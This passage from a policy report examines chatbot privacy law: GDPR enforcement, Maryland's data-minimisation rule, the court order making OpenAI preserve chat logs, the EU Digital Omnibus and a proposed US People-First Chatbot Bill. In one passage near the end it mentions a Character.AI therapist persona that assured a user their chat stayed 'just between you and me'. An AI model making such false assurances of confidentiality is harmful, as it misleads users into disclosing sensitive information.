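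Enforcement is also weak. Only 1.3% of GDPR cases between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine, according to official figures cited by PPC Land. Portugal's regulator opened 3,201 cases in 2025 and issued two fines totaling €47,000. Ireland has imposed billions of euros in fines, but the campaign group noyb said that Ireland had collected only 0.6% of those against major companies, with most of the rest under appeal. In January 2025, the EU's General Court ruled that the Irish regulator couldn't refuse to investigate a complaint about Meta dating from the GDPR's first day.

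The invented chatbot company shows how much the probability of a fine matters. Each user brings in $100 a year, and the safeguard leaves the company $3 per user worse off. For the most serious breaches, the GDPR allows fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover, or €20 million if that is more. If a quarter of the company's users are European, a 4% fine comes to

0.04 × $100 × 4 = $16 per European user.

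The company then gains by adopting the safeguard only if it estimates the yearly chance of the maximum fine at more than 3/16, or about 19%. At a chance of 1.3%, the safeguard would save it only $0.21 in expected fines. The 1.3% figure includes many small complaints, so a famous chatbot probably faces a higher risk, but fines are usually well below the maximum.

If a regulator orders a company to stop its service for four weeks, the company immediately loses $100 × 28/365 = $7.67 per user, whatever happens on appeal. The company can end the loss by changing the product. But a regulator can't use this power often, because a block hurts the people it is meant to protect.

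### What California and Maryland require

All six developers that King and colleagues studied are subject to the California Consumer Privacy Act, and at least five of them train on users' chats by default. This may be legal, because California doesn't require consent before a company trains AI on an adult's conversations. State law does give people the right to see and delete their data and to stop a company from selling it.

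California's minimisation rule requires a company's use of data to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which it collected the data, or to another disclosed purpose that fits the context. A provider that lists "improving our models" among its purposes has a good chance of satisfying this rule, although a regulator could argue that people asking about an illness don't expect their questions to be used that way. Californians can also stop a company from sharing their data with others for targeted advertising, but that right doesn't clearly cover Meta's use of AI chats to choose ads on its own apps.

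Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act, which has applied to companies' handling of data since April 2026, sets a stricter test. A company may collect only the personal data that is reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide or maintain a product the person has requested. Sensitive data, including information about health, must be "strictly necessary" for that purpose, and a company may not sell it even with the person's consent.

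The difference could be large for the user with three weeks of headaches. The chatbot needs the question to answer it, but doesn't strictly need to keep it for training. A provider could argue that training is part of maintaining the product, and no court is known to have settled the point. The state's attorney general enforces the law, and individuals can't sue under it. No large chatbot provider is known to have announced a different default for Maryland, so it isn't yet clear how companies will respond to the law.

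### When law makes companies keep more

Courts and legislators can also force a provider to keep data it would have deleted. In May 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to preserve all ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise delete. The New York Times and other publishers had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that deleted chats might contain evidence. The order covered users of the free, Plus and Pro plans, including those who had deleted a chat or used a temporary one. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or business customers whose contracts ruled out any storage.

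OpenAI's obligation to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, 136 days after the order. Suppose users deleted 1 million chats a day. With its normal 30-day delay, OpenAI would have had 30 million deleted chats in storage at any time. Under the order, it would have had those plus every later deletion, or

1 million × (30 + 136) = 166 million,

which is 5.5 times as many. The court also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. None of the users who wrote them was a party to the case.

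An architecture that never stores the text protects users from a court order to preserve logs better than a promise to delete does, because the company has no logs to preserve. A court might still order a company to start logging, but that would be a more drastic demand than an order to stop deleting.

Safety rules can also lead companies to keep or analyse more user data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, though ordinary chatbots usually fall outside that category. Laws that protect minors give companies a reason to study all users' behaviour. To keep ads away from children, OpenAI estimates users' ages partly from when they use ChatGPT and the general topics they discuss.

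Lawmakers can limit how much user data companies keep for reporting by asking only for totals. California's law on companion chatbots requires operators to report how often they refer users to crisis services, but prohibits them from identifying anyone in the reports. An operator can comply by counting referrals, without keeping the conversations.

### The law in December 2026

The EU may loosen its rules for AI training. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. One change would have narrowed the definition of personal data, so that companies could more easily treat coded records as outside the law. The member states rejected that change in their negotiating position, announced on 21 October in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026).

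The member states agreed on a negotiating position that would make AI training easier. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that companies could train on personal data under legitimate interest, while people would keep a right to object. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the position would also let companies use sensitive data for training under new safeguards.

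The proposed text would change less for chatbot users than it may seem, because European regulators already accepted in 2024 that legitimate interest can sometimes justify AI training, and providers rely on it. The text would make that legal position more secure, and Europeans would still have to opt out to keep their data from being used for training. It is not yet law. The European Parliament does not expect to settle its position until February 2027, and must then negotiate with the Council.

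In the United States, legislators have paid much more attention to chatbots' safety than to privacy. Baker Botts' *AI Chatbot Regulation* (2026) counted 78 chatbot bills in 27 states in the first weeks of the year. According to *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) by FPF, a privacy think tank, concern about self-harm and the protection of young people motivated many of these bills, and Oregon and Washington were about to pass theirs in March. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* noted that privacy clauses were less common, both in state bills and in federal proposals such as the GUARD Act, which would ban companion chatbots for minors.

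Older laws, such as those against wiretapping, provide some of the missing protection. Baker Botts found that lawsuits over alleged illegal wiretapping by companies' chatbots rose from 2 in 2021 to 30 in 2025. These cases mostly concern businesses that put a chatbot on their website, but they show that people will sue when a law allows it.

The most detailed privacy proposal is *People-First Chatbot Bill*, a model bill that Winters, Williams and Bouffard (2026) drafted for three advocacy groups. By July 2026, legislators had introduced versions in Arizona, Illinois, Kansas, Louisiana, Maryland, South Carolina and Vermont, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026). A version is also before the US House as H.R. 9619 (Fairplay, *People-First Chatbot Act introduced in US House*). None is known to have become law. The table compares the June text with existing laws.

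| Law or bill | Training on an adult's chats | Ads chosen from the provider's own chats | Can users sue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's privacy law | Generally allowed if disclosed | Generally allowed | Only over some data breaches |
| Maryland's privacy law | Unclear | Limited for sensitive data | No |
| GDPR | Possible without consent, with a right to object | Usually needs consent if based on past chats | Yes |
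| People-First Chatbot Bill | Only with consent | Banned | Yes |

Under the bill, refusing consent must be at least as easy as giving it, and a provider can't infer consent from inaction. A screen like Anthropic's in 2025, which had the training switch already on, would probably not meet this standard. A provider also couldn't offer a worse product to people who refuse training, which would have ruled out Gemini's old practice of tying chat history to training. Adjusting a model to fix a known risk doesn't count as training, so using data for that purpose would need no consent.

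The bill goes further than European practice on advertising. It would stop a provider from using even the current conversation to choose an ad, which is how ChatGPT's unpersonalised ads in Europe work. It would also ban the sale of chat logs and require government bodies to get a wiretap warrant to obtain them, a higher standard than an ordinary subpoena.

Other clauses are weaker or less well thought out. The bill would let providers keep chats for up to five years, or longer if the bill itself or another law requires it. This cap would bind companies that now have no fixed limit, but it wouldn't shorten Anthropic's current maximum.

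The bill also forbids a provider to present its chatbot as equivalent to a licensed professional, including through "any representation" that a chat is confidential. This would cover the Character.AI therapist's assurance that everything stayed "just between you and me". Read literally, the clause could also stop Meta from truthfully advertising Incognito Chat as confidential, which would give companies less commercial reason to build such a product. A court might read the clause more narrowly because it is in a section about impersonating professionals.

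State laws of this kind also face opposition from the federal government. In 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, but that December President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, as Naidu describes. An executive order can't override a state law. That takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. But a legislature deciding whether to require consent for training now has to expect a lawsuit from the federal government as well as from the industry.
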